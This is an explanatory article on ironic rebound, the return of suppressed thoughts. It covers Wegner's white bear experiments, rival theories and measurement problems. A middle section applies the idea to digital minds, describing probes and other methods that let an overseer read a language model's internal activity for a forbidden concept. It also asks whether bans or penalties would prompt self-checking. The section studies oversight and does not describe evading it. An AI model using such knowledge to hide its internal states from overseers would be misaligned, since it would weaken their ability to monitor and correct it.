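# Ironic rebound: whether forbidden thoughts return, in people and in digital minds

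## What thought suppression is, and why it matters for a mind that can be scanned

Ironic rebound is the return of a thought, often stronger than before, after someone has tried to suppress it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly by asking volunteers not to think about something harmless, usually a white bear, and then counting how often they think about it anyway. The white bear example comes from a travel book.

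Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions* (1863) describes a journey through Western Europe. In a chapter on the French bourgeoisie, he argues that real brotherhood requires people to give themselves up for everyone else without the least thought of what they might get in return. He compares avoiding that thought to trying not to think of a polar bear. If you set yourself the task, he writes, "the cursed thing will come to mind every minute". He concludes that people can't become this generous by trying, and that the generosity has to be in their nature already.

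Maria Konnikova writes in Scientific American's *What Do Polar Bears and Social Faux Pas Have in Common?* that the line intrigued the social psychologist Daniel Wegner so much that he decided to test it. Harvard University's *Thought Suppression* page, which lists Wegner's work, traces the idea to the 1863 book, but *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), the paper by Wegner, Schneider and colleagues that started the field, says the young Dostoevsky set the puzzle to his brother, who stayed perplexed for a long while. In their study, students who tried not to think of a white bear still thought of it more than once a minute. When the experimenter then invited them to think of it, they did so more often than students who had been invited to from the start. Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed success.

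A person who plans not to think of a white bear has a plan that includes a white bear. Wegner and colleagues point out that to carry out the plan completely, the person would have to suppress the plan as well, and so would have to know and not know at the same time. So it isn't surprising if a ban brings the thought to mind at least once. Whether it brings more of the thought than some alternative would is a separate question, and the answer depends on which alternative is used for comparison.

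### What counts as suppression, and what counts as backfiring

The *target thought* is the thought that a person tries, or has been told, not to have. *Thought suppression* is a deliberate attempt to keep it out of mind, or to push it out once it has arrived. This differs from Freud's repression, which is unconscious. Niczyporuk's (2025) review of the field, *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, adds that the attempt has to come when the thought is likely to intrude or just has. A dieter who stands at a bakery window and tries not to think about cake is suppressing the thought, while one who walks home by a street without a bakery is avoiding cake.

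It is less settled whether using a fixed substitute counts as suppression, as in "whenever cake comes to mind, think of a red car". Niczyporuk counts substitution as one way of suppressing. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020), which pooled earlier experiments, left out studies that gave people a single distractor, because that instruction gives them something to approach and so looks more like concentration. Anyone who offers a cure for rebound should say which definition they are using, since thinking about red cars may be a different task from suppressing thoughts of cake.

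Suppression can backfire while it is going on or afterwards. *Immediate enhancement* means more target thoughts during suppression than in a comparison group. *Rebound* means more target thoughts after suppression ends than in a comparison group that did not suppress. People who complain that trying not to think about something makes it worse usually don't distinguish the two, but one can occur without the other. Someone might avoid thinking about cake all afternoon and then think about little else all evening, which would be rebound without immediate enhancement.

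*Persistence* is weaker than either. The target stays more active than if nobody had mentioned it, but no more active than a bare mention would have made it. Someone who hears "don't think about cake" thinks about cake about as much as if they had heard "there was cake at work today". The "don't" fails to clear the thought away, but it doesn't strengthen it. An anecdote in which the white bear merely comes to mind is evidence of persistence at most.

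### Compared with what?

Suppose a man on a diet has five minutes to wait for a bus. A friend tells him not to think about chocolate cake, and he thinks about it six times. To tell whether the advice backfired, an experimenter would need to know how often he would have thought about cake without it, and would find out by giving similar men different instructions at the same bus stop. Experimenters commonly use four *comparison conditions*. The counts below are imaginary.

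| Comparison condition | What the friend says | Cake thoughts in five minutes | How the dieter's six looks beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to think of the target | "Think about chocolate cake." | 15 | A clear success |
| Free to think of anything | "Think about whatever you like, cake included, and tell me when it's cake." | 8 | A modest success |
| Target merely mentioned | "There was chocolate cake at work today." | 6 | No effect either way |
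| Target never mentioned | Nothing about cake | 1 | A bad failure |

So the same six thoughts can count as a success, a modest success, no difference or a failure, depending on the comparison. The right word for this result is persistence, because the man thought about cake more often after the ban than he would have if nobody had mentioned it, and exactly as often as he would have after a passing remark about it.

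Wang and colleagues would call it a success. They compare suppressors only with people who concentrate on the target, so by their standard the dieter would have to pass fifteen to show immediate enhancement. They chose this comparison because concentrating, like suppressing, is an effort that can fail, whereas someone thinking freely has no goal to miss. The result also best deserves the word "ironic" when people trying to avoid a thought have it more than people trying to have it.

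This is a demanding test in one way, because people told to think of cake will usually think of it a lot. It is lenient in another way, which shows if everyone at the bus stop also has to hold a phone number in memory, a second demand that psychologists call *cognitive load*. The men concentrating on cake may then lose track of it, and the suppressors can end up thinking of cake more than those men do partly for that reason. A gap between the groups doesn't by itself show which group changed.

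For a dieter, free thought seems the better comparison, because the alternative to suppressing thoughts of cake is usually to leave them alone, not to concentrate on them. But free thought isn't completely free in the standard white bear procedure. As Niczyporuk describes it, people in both groups have to signal whenever they think of the target, so even the free thinkers have heard about the bear and have a reason to look out for it.

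Comparing a ban with a bare mention isolates the effect of the prohibition, since both men have heard the word "cake" but only one has been told not to think about it. Comparing a ban with silence measures the whole effect of raising the subject, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to issue a ban at all. Silence is hard to test on people, because an experimenter can't ask a volunteer to ring a bell at every thought of cake without mentioning cake. Having volunteers think aloud partly avoids this problem, but it misses whatever they leave unsaid.

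Measuring rebound also means choosing which periods to compare, because there are now two. Suppose the friend lifts the ban after five minutes and tells everyone to think about cake. A man who has already spent five minutes thinking about it may be bored by now, and the dieter will then seem to rebound just because the subject is fresh. Some experimenters avoid this problem by comparing the dieter's second period with the other man's first, when cake was new to both. But then the dieter has been at the bus stop for longer. No arrangement is perfect, so to interpret a result of "more than the control group", readers need to know what the control group was doing, and when.

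### Minds that other people can read

The evidence that a person is having a forbidden thought is mostly their own report. A *digital mind*, a mind that runs on computers, could be much less private.

One kind would be a *brain emulation*, a program that reproduces how a particular person's brain works from a very detailed scan of it. A good enough copy should have that person's memories and habits, including whatever makes suppressed thoughts return. Nobody has yet made one from a human brain. *Language models*, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, already exist. A language model is an artificial network that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. It isn't a copy of anyone's brain, so there is less reason to assume that it shares the brain's quirks. But it has to process the words of a ban to obey it, and those words include the target.

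Both kinds of mind work through patterns of activity. In an emulation, this would be the firing of simulated brain cells; in a language model, it is long lists of numbers that change as they pass through processing stages called layers. The pattern that stands for a concept is that concept's *internal representation*. The computer has to hold all this activity to run, so someone with access can in principle record it and search it for the representation of cake. Identifying which pattern stands for cake is harder than recording the activity, and nobody has had the chance to try it on an emulated human brain.

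Researchers have working methods for scanning language models. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, use one of the simplest, a *probe*. They collect a model's activity on text involving a concept and on closely matched text without it, then fit a formula that tells the two apart. The formula multiplies each number in the activity by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the concept is recoverable from the activity. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a method that finds, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word at some later point. Researchers can then look for those patterns at any moment and get a list of words, many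 of which the model never writes down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turn the activity into explanations in ordinary language.

With scores available, the earlier definitions become inequalities. Write *f* for the probe's score for "white bear" under a given instruction. Immediate enhancement, with a mention as the comparison, is

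*f*(suppressed) > *f*(mentioned),

and persistence is

*f*(mentioned) ≥ *f*(suppressed) > *f*(never mentioned).

Ramnauth and Scassellati separate a full white bear effect from a weaker one in nearly this way, but the label of their "direct mention" condition can mislead. Its sample prompt, "Include white bear in the description", tells the model to use the concept. This is closer to telling the dieter to think about cake than to remarking that there was some at work. A model's result could therefore fall below the level this instruction produces and still exceed what a passing mention would produce.

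A score also differs from the dieter's six thoughts, which he noticed having. Ramnauth and Scassellati caution that a probe can find information in a model without showing that it affects what the model does. Many bans on language models also restrict what they say without addressing what they represent. In their example, a model is told to describe a kitchen and leave out knives. It might never write "knife" and still drift towards cutting boards and chopping. Someone reading the model's activity might conclude that it had disobeyed, even though it would pass a word count.

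### Who is watching

There are two ways for a mind to be under watch for a forbidden thought, and they may have quite different effects.

In self-checking, the mind itself looks for the unwanted thought. Wegner (2009), in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*, describes a person who looks around the room for anything that isn't a white bear, while a small part of the mind watches for thoughts of the bear in order to dismiss them. That part needs some notion of what it is looking for. On Wegner's account, searching for the thought makes it a little more likely to occur.

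An *overseer* is a party that reads a mind's internal activity from outside and can forbid or penalise some of its thoughts. It could read a copy of the record on another computer an hour later. The overseer needs to know what a white bear is to look for thoughts of one, but the mind doesn't need to be thinking about a white bear or know that anyone is looking. If rebound comes from the mind's own search for the forbidden thought, there is no obvious reason to expect silent reading from outside to cause it.

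But an overseer enforcing a ban will probably announce it or penalise the banned thought. An announcement tells the mind which thought to avoid. Penalties without an announcement leave the mind to work out what they are for, and if it does, it has a motive to start checking itself for the thought. If the dieter learns that a clerk is reading his thoughts and will fine him for each one about cake, knowing about the fines may well make him think of cake, even though the reading itself does not.

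Would a digital mind suffer rebound if someone forbade it a thought and watched for lapses? If so, could the people who run it remove the effect without doing too much harm? Removing it would probably do some harm, because self-checking is useful. Wegner mentions cyclists who avoid a rut and guests who carry red wine across a carpet without spilling it, partly because they are alert to the accident they want to avoid. An engineer who deleted the self-checking might get a calmer mind that makes more mistakes. Deleting the mind's internal representation of the forbidden thought would leave the self-checking intact, but a mind without the concept of a white bear couldn't think about white bears even when it encountered one.

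## Theories of why a forbidden thought might return

A dieter who wants to stop thinking about cake needs something else to think about and a way to notice when the thought of cake returns. Wegner's *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994) assigns these two tasks to separate mental processes and explains both the successes and the failures of suppression by the balance between them. This is the best-known explanation of rebound, but there are at least four others. These explanations make different predictions, and several could be true together.

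### Ironic process theory

The *operating process* searches for thoughts that fit the state of mind a person wants. A dieter trying not to think about cake can think about almost anything else, such as a holiday or the bus timetable. This search is conscious and takes effort. The *monitoring process* searches for signs of failure, which for the dieter are thoughts of cake. It takes little effort and runs outside the dieter's awareness.

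Say he has become interested in the timetable and has stopped looking for distractions. A smell from the bakery activates the idea of cake before he is conscious of it. The monitoring process detects this and restarts the operating process, which searches for a new distraction. If it finds one in time, he never becomes aware of the idea. Otherwise he thinks of cake and has to start again. In *Why the Mind Wanders* (1997), Wegner compares the two processes to the "operate" and "test" units in earlier theorists' models of control systems. A thermostat works in roughly this way, where a heater changes the temperature and a thermometer checks it.

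In Wegner's theory, the monitoring process that checks for a forbidden thought also makes that thought more likely. The argument has two steps. First, a check for thoughts of cake must hold some trace of cake, or it couldn't recognise them. This is hard to deny. Second, holding the trace makes thoughts of cake more likely to reach awareness, much as reading the word "cake" would, an effect psychologists call *priming*. The second step doesn't follow from the first, because a monitor can detect something without affecting it, as a thermometer measures a room's temperature without cooling the room. Wegner stressed in 2009 that he meant an active search, unlike the passive monitor in many other control theories. The second step seems plausible for a brain, where recognising cake and imagining it probably draw on much of the same machinery. It is still an assumption, though an engineer could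 test it in a digital mind by removing the check and counting how often the thought returned.

The operating process needs attention, so anything else that takes attention, such as stress, hurry or a phone number to remember, weakens it, while the monitoring process needs so little that it continues. Wang and colleagues, drawing on a 2000 review by Wenzlaff and Wegner, describe an operating process that fills the mind with other things, so that the monitoring process seldom finds the target. Under load there are fewer distractions but the search continues, and a dieter may think of cake more than if he had never tried to avoid it. The 1987 recordings fit the part about distraction. Wegner and colleagues noticed that the thought of the white bear nearly always came back when a student had finished a sentence or a thought and fallen silent, which is when a distraction runs out.

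The theory is less clear about what happens when the effort stops. According to Niczyporuk's recent review, the operating process ends at once, and if the monitoring process carries on for a while, nothing holds back the thoughts it has primed, so they rebound. Yet in Wegner's 1997 account, monitoring lasts only as long as the person intends to control his thoughts, and a dieter whose friend has lifted the ban no longer intends to. For him to rebound, the priming has to outlast the monitoring that caused it. This problem doesn't arise if the dieter is too tired to keep distracting himself but still wants the thoughts to stop, because he still intends to control them. In another recent review, Wang and colleagues attribute rebound mostly to a different mechanism, negative cueing.

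Wegner applies the theory to concentration too. When someone tries to concentrate on the full stop at the end of a sentence, the monitoring process searches for everything else, such as noises next door or thoughts of lunch. Because it has so many targets, it primes each one only slightly. When someone suppresses a thought, the process has a single target and primes it more strongly. That target is also an obvious reminder of what the person was trying to do. Wegner therefore expects suppression to backfire more noticeably than concentration.

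### The theory in numbers

An invented example makes it easier to see what each assumption contributes. Suppose that thoughts of cake come to the dieter 2 times a minute when he isn't suppressing them, and that monitoring raises this to 3. Distraction then blocks some share of them. If *b* is the ordinary rate, *m* is the amount that monitoring adds and *d* is the share that distraction blocks, the number of cake thoughts a minute is

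(*b* + *m*) × (1 − *d*).

This example assumes that distraction blocks 80 percent of his thoughts of cake when his attention is free, 20 percent when he is under mental load, and none once he stops trying. The last column of the table shows the results if checking for thoughts of cake did not make them more likely.

| Situation | Share blocked | Cake thoughts a minute, monitoring adds 1 | Cake thoughts a minute, monitoring adds 0 |
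|---|---|---|---|
| Never suppressed | none | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Suppressing, attention free | 80% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Suppressing under load | 20% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Just after he stops trying | none | 3.0 | 2.0 |

With his attention free, he suppresses the thought well, even though monitoring works against him. Under load, the rate rises to 2.4, above the ordinary rate of 2, which is immediate enhancement. Just after he stops suppressing, it reaches 3, which is rebound. When *m* is zero, both ironic effects disappear, and even if distraction fails completely, the rate only returns to 2.

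Immediate enhancement is the more fragile of the two effects. It occurs only if distraction blocks less than *m*/(*b* + *m*) of the thoughts, which here is a third. A milder load that left the dieter able to block 40 percent would give 1.8 thoughts a minute, so suppression would still help. The load must also leave the monitoring process largely intact. If remembering a phone number cut the boost from 1 to 0.2, he would have 1.76 thoughts a minute, still fewer than if he had not tried to suppress them. The effect also depends on the comparison group. If having to report thoughts of cake raised the free thinkers' rate from 2 to 2.5, the dieter's 2.4 would no longer count as enhancement.

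In this model, rebound depends on how long the boost lasts, not on load. If the boost halves every two minutes, the dieter has about 12.4 thoughts of cake in the five minutes after he stops suppressing them, compared with 10 for someone who never suppressed. If it halves every six seconds, the difference is about a seventh of a thought, which is too small for an experiment to detect.

Setting *m* to zero is also different from removing the monitoring process. In the last column, the dieter still checks for thoughts of cake, and the check still restarts his search for distractions. Without it, his distractions would probably lapse more often. If he then blocked only 60 percent of the thoughts, he would think of cake 0.8 times a minute, compared with 0.6 when he had a monitoring process that primed the thought.

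### Four other explanations

*Negative cueing*, from the 1987 paper, is the older of Wegner's two explanations. A person trying not to think of a white bear distracts himself with a lamp, then a bookshelf, then his shoes. He chooses each one because it isn't a white bear, and so he comes to associate it with the bear. Later he glances at the lamp and thinks of the bear again. This explains rebound without a monitoring process that outlasts the ban, because the associations stay in memory. It could also explain some of the difficulty during suppression, because a person who runs out of new distractions has to return to earlier ones that now remind him of the bear.

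The psychologists Jens Förster and Nira Liberman's theory of *motivational inference* focuses instead on what people conclude from their own difficulties. The dieter struggles to keep cake out of mind and keeps failing, so he concludes that he must really want to think about it. This conclusion creates or strengthens the wish, which keeps thoughts of cake close to awareness until the ban ends and he satisfies it by thinking about cake.

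Two findings in *A motivational model of post-suppressional rebound* support this. First, rebound disappeared when people could blame the difficulty on something external. A dieter who believes that roadworks are making it hard to control his thoughts has no reason to conclude that he wants cake. Second, expressing the thought after suppressing it made it less accessible, as you would expect if expression satisfied a wish. If the wish is real, it might also affect what people do. In *Aggressive, funny, and thirsty*, Denzler, Förster and colleagues found that people who had suppressed thoughts of thirst later drank more.

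The first of these findings is hard to explain with ironic process theory, in which the monitoring process primes the target whatever the person believes about his difficulty suppressing it. But motivational inference doesn't easily explain the return of thoughts that nobody could want. A grieving man who can't stop picturing an accident is unlikely to decide that he must enjoy it. He might decide that some part of him needs to think about it, which would roughly fit the theory but stretch the meaning of "wish".

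*Reactance* is the resentment people feel when someone restricts their freedom, and it makes the forbidden option more attractive. On this view, the friend's "don't think about cake" makes cake thoughts appealing, and the dieter indulges once he can. Wegner and colleagues considered this explanation in 1987 and rejected it because of their other group, students who were told to think of a white bear first and to suppress the thought afterward. The first instruction also restricted their freedom, so reactance should have made them want to avoid the bear. They should then have been unusually good at suppressing it, by about as much as the students who suppressed first rebounded. Instead, they showed about 7.3 signs of the thought in five minutes of suppression, counting bell rings and spoken mentions, against 6.3 for the students who suppressed first. The difference was well within chance and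 in the opposite direction from the one reactance predicts.

This argument against reactance is good if an order to think of something restricts people as much as an order not to, which isn't obvious. A student told to think of a white bear can still let his mind wander between thoughts of it, while a ban applies for the whole five minutes. White bears are also a poor test of reactance, because few people value their freedom to think about them. Reactance seems likelier when a friend lectures a dieter about cake. Niczyporuk still lists it among the possible explanations.

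The simplest explanation is *priming by the instruction*. The words "white bear" bring white bears to mind, whether or not "do not" comes before them. This predicts that the thought will persist, but not that it will return more strongly after suppression. Priming could still produce a small apparent rebound in the 1987 design, because the suppressors had heard about the bear in two sets of instructions by the time they were invited to think of it, while the comparison group had heard about it in only one.

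### Where the predictions differ

Most of the predictions below follow from the theories' mechanisms, and the theories' supporters might adjust some of them. The first column covers the effect of a load during suppression, and the next two cover rebound.

| Theory | Adding a load | Moving to a new room after suppression | Using one fixed distractor | A ban that never names its target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
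| Ironic processes | More target thoughts, perhaps more than with free thinking | No change | Less rebound, if the distractor becomes the goal | No effect until the person works out the target |
| Negative cueing | No direct effect | Less rebound | Less rebound, if the distractor stays away | No effect until the person works out the target |
| Motivational inference | Less rebound later, if the person blames the load | No change | Less rebound, if it makes suppression easier | No effect until the person notices a struggle |
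| Reactance | No direct effect | No change, if the ban-giver is still there | No reduction | Resentment, but with no particular thought to attach to |
| Priming by the instruction | The same for a ban and a mention | No change | The same for a ban and a mention | No effect |

Load is the best test of ironic process theory, because no other theory on the list clearly predicts that a second task will make suppressors have the forbidden thought more often than people who are thinking freely. Load might instead just make people forget the instruction. Wegner considers this possibility for experiments on concentration, and points out that people who forgot what to concentrate on would treat targets and other items alike. By the same reasoning, a dieter who forgot the ban would return to his ordinary 2 thoughts a minute, but wouldn't exceed that rate.

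Rebound after a load is much less informative, because Wang and colleagues expect it with or without one. Without a load, people find plenty of distractors, which later remind them of the target. With a load, they find fewer, but their repeated failures leave the target highly accessible. Both explanations are reasonable, but the result is unlikely to count against a theory that can use either. Motivational inference makes a prediction that is easier to disprove. If the dieter knows that remembering a phone number is making suppression hard, he has an excuse for failing, so he should rebound less than someone who struggled for no visible reason.

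Changing rooms mainly tests negative cueing, because people who distracted themselves with objects in the room, such as a lamp or a bookshelf, leave those reminders behind. Someone who distracted himself by thinking about his holiday takes his reminder with him. A wish to think about cake or a monitoring process would also persist after the move, but reactance might not if the person who imposed the ban stayed in the old room.

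Using a single distractor, such as a red car, is a popular remedy. It reduced later preoccupation with the white bear in the second of the 1987 experiments, but that result does little to separate the theories. According to negative cueing, a person who always thinks of a red car creates one reminder of the bear instead of many, so the thought should return mainly when he sees a red car. According to motivational inference, a ready-made distraction makes the task easier, so he has less reason to suspect that he wants the thought. Ironic process theory can also explain the result. If his goal is to think of a red car, his monitoring process looks for anything else, and white bears get only a small share of the priming. Reactance fits worst, since the experimenter has now forbidden one thought and ordered another.

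Some bans name only a category. Wegner and colleagues cite work from the 1940s in which experimenters told people not to mention colours when responding to words. People often mentioned them anyway, even under threat of electric shock. They couldn't have known in advance which colour would come up. If Wegner is right that a monitoring process primes more strongly when it has less to look for, a ban on all colours should make "green" less intrusive than a ban on green would. The theory that the instruction itself primes the thought predicts the same, because the word "colours" brings green to mind less reliably than "green" does.

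Suppose a clerk fines a dieter whenever he thinks of cake, but doesn't tell him which subject is forbidden. At first, the dieter would have no reason to look at a lamp and think of it as "not cake". Once he began to suspect that the forbidden subject was cake, he could check only by thinking about cake and seeing whether the clerk fined him again.

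## Laboratory experiments that count forbidden thoughts

In two 1987 experiments, Wegner's group counted people's thoughts of a white bear, before anyone had proposed a monitoring process to explain such thoughts. The group did not design the experiments to distinguish between the later theories, but the results are relevant to several of them, and much of the later laboratory work builds on the same procedure.

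### The tape recorder and the bell

Wegner and colleagues recruited 34 psychology students at Trinity University in Texas. Each sat alone with a tape recorder and said aloud whatever came to mind. After a practice run, the experimenter told half of them to try not to think of a white bear for five minutes, and then to try to think of one for five more. The other half did the two tasks in reverse order. In both periods, the students had to ring a bell whenever they said "white bear" or a white bear came to mind. Coders then listened to the tapes and counted each time a student rang the bell, mentioned a white bear or did both at once.

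On average, the students gave 6.78 signs of the thought while suppressing it and 19.22 while trying to have it. About two-thirds of the signs during suppression were rings without a mention, so a transcript would have left out most of them. Students who thought of the bear on purpose after suppressing it gave 22.06 signs, compared with 16.38 for those who started by thinking of it on purpose. This difference of about a third is the original rebound effect. If suppression had no effect, a difference that large would occur less than one time in twenty.

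In three of the four periods, the students rang the bell less often as the minutes passed, presumably because they ran out of things to think about white bears. Only those thinking of the bear after suppressing it rang more often over time. This doesn't fit well with the idea that rebound is priming left over from the monitoring process, because leftover priming should be strongest just after the ban ends and then fade. Negative cueing explains the rise slightly better, since the lamp and the bookshelf are still in the room, but a fixed set of reminders should produce a steady rate. The trend looked weaker in the second experiment, though, so there may not be much to explain.

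Among students who thought of the bear first, those who reported it a lot in one period tended to report it a lot in the other. The correlation was .55, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Among students who suppressed first, it was −.10, and those who had kept the bear out went on to think about it as much as those who had failed. Wegner and colleagues used this against the theory that people who catch themselves thinking of bears despite a ban conclude that they must like thinking of them. Motivational inference came later but has a similar problem, because the students who failed most had the most reason to conclude that they wanted the thought, although a student could struggle hard without many lapses. Both correlations are rough, with only 17 students in each group. Still, three further groups of ten students showed the same lack of correlation, whether they reported their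 thoughts by bell, by talking or by both.

The weakest part of the design is the order of the tasks. The suppressors had already spent five extra minutes thinking aloud beside a bell when they began to think of the bear on purpose. In a follow-up by Wegner's group, students who skipped the practice run reported fewer thoughts of the bear during suppression, perhaps because people have to get comfortable with thinking aloud before they will admit to lapses. If practice makes people report more, the suppressors' extra five minutes could have raised their later count without any rebound. A third group that talked about anything they liked for five minutes before thinking of a white bear could have settled this, but neither of the 1987 experiments had one.

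### One red Volkswagen

The second experiment repeated both orders and added a third group. These students also suppressed the thought first, but the experimenter told them to think of a red Volkswagen if a white bear came to mind. Wegner and colleagues call this *focused distraction*. The table gives the average number of signs in each five-minute period of both experiments. The last column divides the second count by the first.

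| Experiment and group | Students | Signs while suppressing | Signs while thinking of the bear on purpose | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: suppressed first | 17 | 6.30 | 22.06 | 3.5 |
| 1: thought of it first | 17 | 7.27 | 16.38 | 2.3 |
| 2: suppressed first | 17 | 9.17 | 34.05 | 3.7 |
| 2: thought of it first | 15 | 4.13 | 15.47 | 3.7 |
| 2: suppressed first, with the Volkswagen | 17 | 5.94 | 21.00 | 3.5 |

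The rebound was much larger this time, at 34.05 signs against 15.47. With the Volkswagen, the count fell to 21.00, which removes about 70 percent of the gap. The remaining difference could have been due to chance.

But the suppressors in the second experiment were already reporting more bears during suppression, 9.17 against 4.13. Wegner and colleagues couldn't say why, but they raised the possibility that this group was readier to report its thoughts. The ratios make that a serious possibility, because every group in the experiment gave about three and a half times as many signs when thinking of the bear as when suppressing it. A group that happened to include several people who rang the bell readily would produce that result without any rebound, and the Volkswagen group might have done better only because it had fewer such people. In the first experiment the ratios do differ, as they should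 if rebound is real.

The ratios aren't conclusive either, because students who had already spent five minutes thinking about white bears may have been tired of the subject by the time they had to suppress it. A better check is how long the students talked about the bear. The ordinary suppressors spent 7.71 seconds on it while suppressing, slightly less than either of the other groups, so by this measure they didn't start from a higher level. They then spent 115.53 seconds on it when thinking of it on purpose, compared with 64.87 for the students who did this first and 65.18 for the Volkswagen group. This is the best evidence for rebound in the second experiment, but the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

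Thinking of the Volkswagen did little to help the students while they were doing it. They talked about the car for about seven seconds at a time, yet still thought of the bear more than once a minute. Students who mentioned the car more often also tended to report more thoughts of the bear, as expected, since the bear was their signal to think of the car. If negative cueing is right, students who used the car more should have thought of the bear less later. They thought of it slightly more, though the difference was no larger than chance could explain. Focused distraction seems to help afterwards, but the experiment gives little reason to think that negative cueing is why.

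Neither experiment shows immediate enhancement. Students who were trying not to think of the bear thought of it far less than students who were trying to, and no group was left to think freely. The evidence that suppression can increase a thought while people are still suppressing it comes from experiments that gave them a second task at the same time.

### Adding a second task

Wegner and Erber (1992), in *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts*, used time pressure as the cognitive load. People responded to prompt words with whatever came to mind while trying either not to think of a word such as "house" or to concentrate on it. Under time pressure, those suppressing "house" were more likely to say it in response to "home" than those concentrating on it. This is immediate enhancement by the demanding standard that Wang and colleagues later adopted.

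In a second experiment, people named the colours in which words appeared, again while suppressing a word or concentrating on it. Suppressors under mental load took longer to name the colour of the forbidden word than suppressors without a load or people who were concentrating on the word. Slow answers are a sign that the word's meaning interferes with naming its colour.

The word-association result compares suppression with concentration under load, and such a comparison can't show which group changed. The colour-naming result is less open to this problem. Suppressors with a load were slower than suppressors without one, so the load affected the suppressors. A general slowing effect of load doesn't explain this, because the load didn't similarly slow the people who were concentrating.

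Wegner, Erber and Zanakos (1993) tested the same idea on moods in *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought*. People recalled a happy or a sad event while trying to feel better, trying to feel worse, or with no instruction about mood. Those with no other task changed their mood as intended, but those who also had to rehearse a nine-digit number reported that their mood had moved the opposite way. Annoyance at rehearsing the number could explain why people trying to cheer up felt worse, but not why people trying to feel worse felt better. In a second experiment, people tried to control thoughts related to a mood, and under mental load those thoughts came to mind more readily.

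A third experiment from the same group had a more natural comparison condition. *Suppression as a Stereotype Control Strategy* (Monteith, Sherman and Devine, 1998) describes how Wegner, Erber and Bowman had people finish sentences such as "Women who go out with a lot of men are...", which invite either a sexist ending or a harmless one like "popular". They told half the people to avoid being sexist and gave the rest no such instruction. With ten seconds to answer, the people avoiding sexism gave fewer sexist endings than the others. When both groups had to answer at once, the people avoiding sexism gave more.

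That looks like what ironic process theory predicts, but Monteith and colleagues aren't convinced. The hurried people who were trying to avoid sexism gave about as many sexist endings as unhurried people with no instructions, so on that comparison hurry only cancelled out the benefit of trying. The disagreement is over which group shows a person's ordinary level of sexism. Comparing people under equal time pressure seems fairer because it isolates the effect of the instruction. But part of the gap between the two hurried groups arises because uninstructed people apparently gave fewer sexist endings when hurried than when they had time, which ironic process theory doesn't explain.

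These experiments were fairly small. In *Taming the white bear*, Wallaert, Ward and Mann (2023) note that their sample of 108 was almost 30 percent larger than those of seven out of eight earlier studies. Those eight studies come from publications that include the 1987, 1992 and 1993 papers. So most of the earlier samples had about 84 people or fewer, split between several conditions.

### Measuring readiness without asking

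The colour-naming task works because adults can't easily stop themselves from reading. Someone who has to say "blue" when they see "house" in blue letters also takes in the word's meaning. If they are already half thinking about houses, the meaning distracts them more and they name the colour more slowly. Other timed tasks detect such thoughts differently. In word association under time pressure, people tend to first say the word closest to mind. In a word-recognition task, people decide whether a string of letters is a real word, and unlike in colour naming, they respond faster if the word was already close to mind.

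None of these tasks requires people to report what they are thinking. Wegner and Smart (1997) argue in *Deep Cognitive Activation* that the tasks therefore measure something different from self-report. A bell ring shows that a thought is conscious, while a timed task shows that it is accessible. For example, when a patient in a dentist's chair is picturing a beach, the thought of the drill may well be more accessible. Wegner and Smart call the state of the drill thought *deep activation*, meaning that it is ready to surface but isn't conscious.

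If this is right, successful suppression should often produce a low count of reported thoughts together with signs of high readiness on a timed task. In his 2009 review, Wegner wrote that suppressed thoughts return only sporadically during suppression when people report what they are thinking, but that automatic measures show the return readily. The theory therefore predicts that the two measures will often disagree, which makes it harder to refute, since it fits both a high count of reported thoughts and a low count with slow colour naming. To clearly contradict the theory, suppressors would have to report few forbidden thoughts under load and also name the forbidden word's colour as quickly as everyone else.

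Slow colour naming has a more basic problem as evidence that a thought is about to return, because the task itself shows people the forbidden word. Suppose a dieter isn't thinking about cake until he sees the word "cake" in green letters and hesitates before naming the colour. His hesitation shows that he notices cake quickly, as a monitoring process would need to, but not that he would have thought of cake without the prompt. The task therefore supports Wegner's claim that the mind keeps a trace of the target better than it supports his next claim, that the trace brings the thought to mind. Word association is somewhat better evidence for the second claim because people come up with the forbidden word themselves, though the cue "home" strongly hints at it.

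Najmi and Wegner (2008), in *The gravity of unwanted thoughts*, used word recognition to test whether related words bring a suppressed thought to mind, or the reverse. People suppressed a thought or concentrated on it, then judged whether strings of letters were words. When people suppressed a thought such as "house" under mental load, seeing a related word such as "home" first made them quicker to recognise "house". Seeing "house" first didn't make them quicker to recognise related words.

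The 1987 tapes fit this pattern. During suppression, thoughts of the bear were isolated interruptions of about 1.4 seconds each, while students thinking of it on purpose mostly mentioned it within a longer story about bears. It makes sense that people who want to get rid of a thought don't follow it up. The difference also means that a suppressed thought isn't just a more active version of an ordinary one, as one might conclude from only counting reports or milliseconds.

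Timing can also make the measures disagree. Wegner and Smart describe an experiment by Greenberg and colleagues in which people thought about their own death and then completed fragments such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Death-related endings were rare immediately afterwards but became more common after people had spent some time on a distracting task. Nobody had told them to suppress anything, but Wegner and Smart suggest that they did so anyway and that the distraction undid their efforts. Whatever the explanation, testing readiness immediately would have led to a different conclusion than testing it a few minutes later.

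People can also decide what to say. In an experiment by Wegner and Gold, participants suppressed thoughts of a former partner and were then encouraged to talk about that person. Those who still regretted the loss said very little, so the number of words they spoke showed no rebound. But their skin conductance, which depends on sweat and increases with emotional arousal, rose. Wegner and Smart think that these people went on suppressing the thought because it upset them. That is plausible, but skin conductance measures arousal in general, so a researcher can't tell from it whether someone is thinking about an old partner or is embarrassed by the question.

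In an earlier experiment, people trying not to think about sex had raised skin conductance, comparable to that of people deliberately thinking about it. Over half an hour, the suppressors' skin conductance rose and fell with the number of intrusions they reported each minute. The two measures were not linked among people deliberately thinking about sex or people suppressing an unemotional topic. For emotional thoughts, then, reported intrusions do seem to reflect real events, and the problem with self-report is more likely to be the thoughts people don't report.

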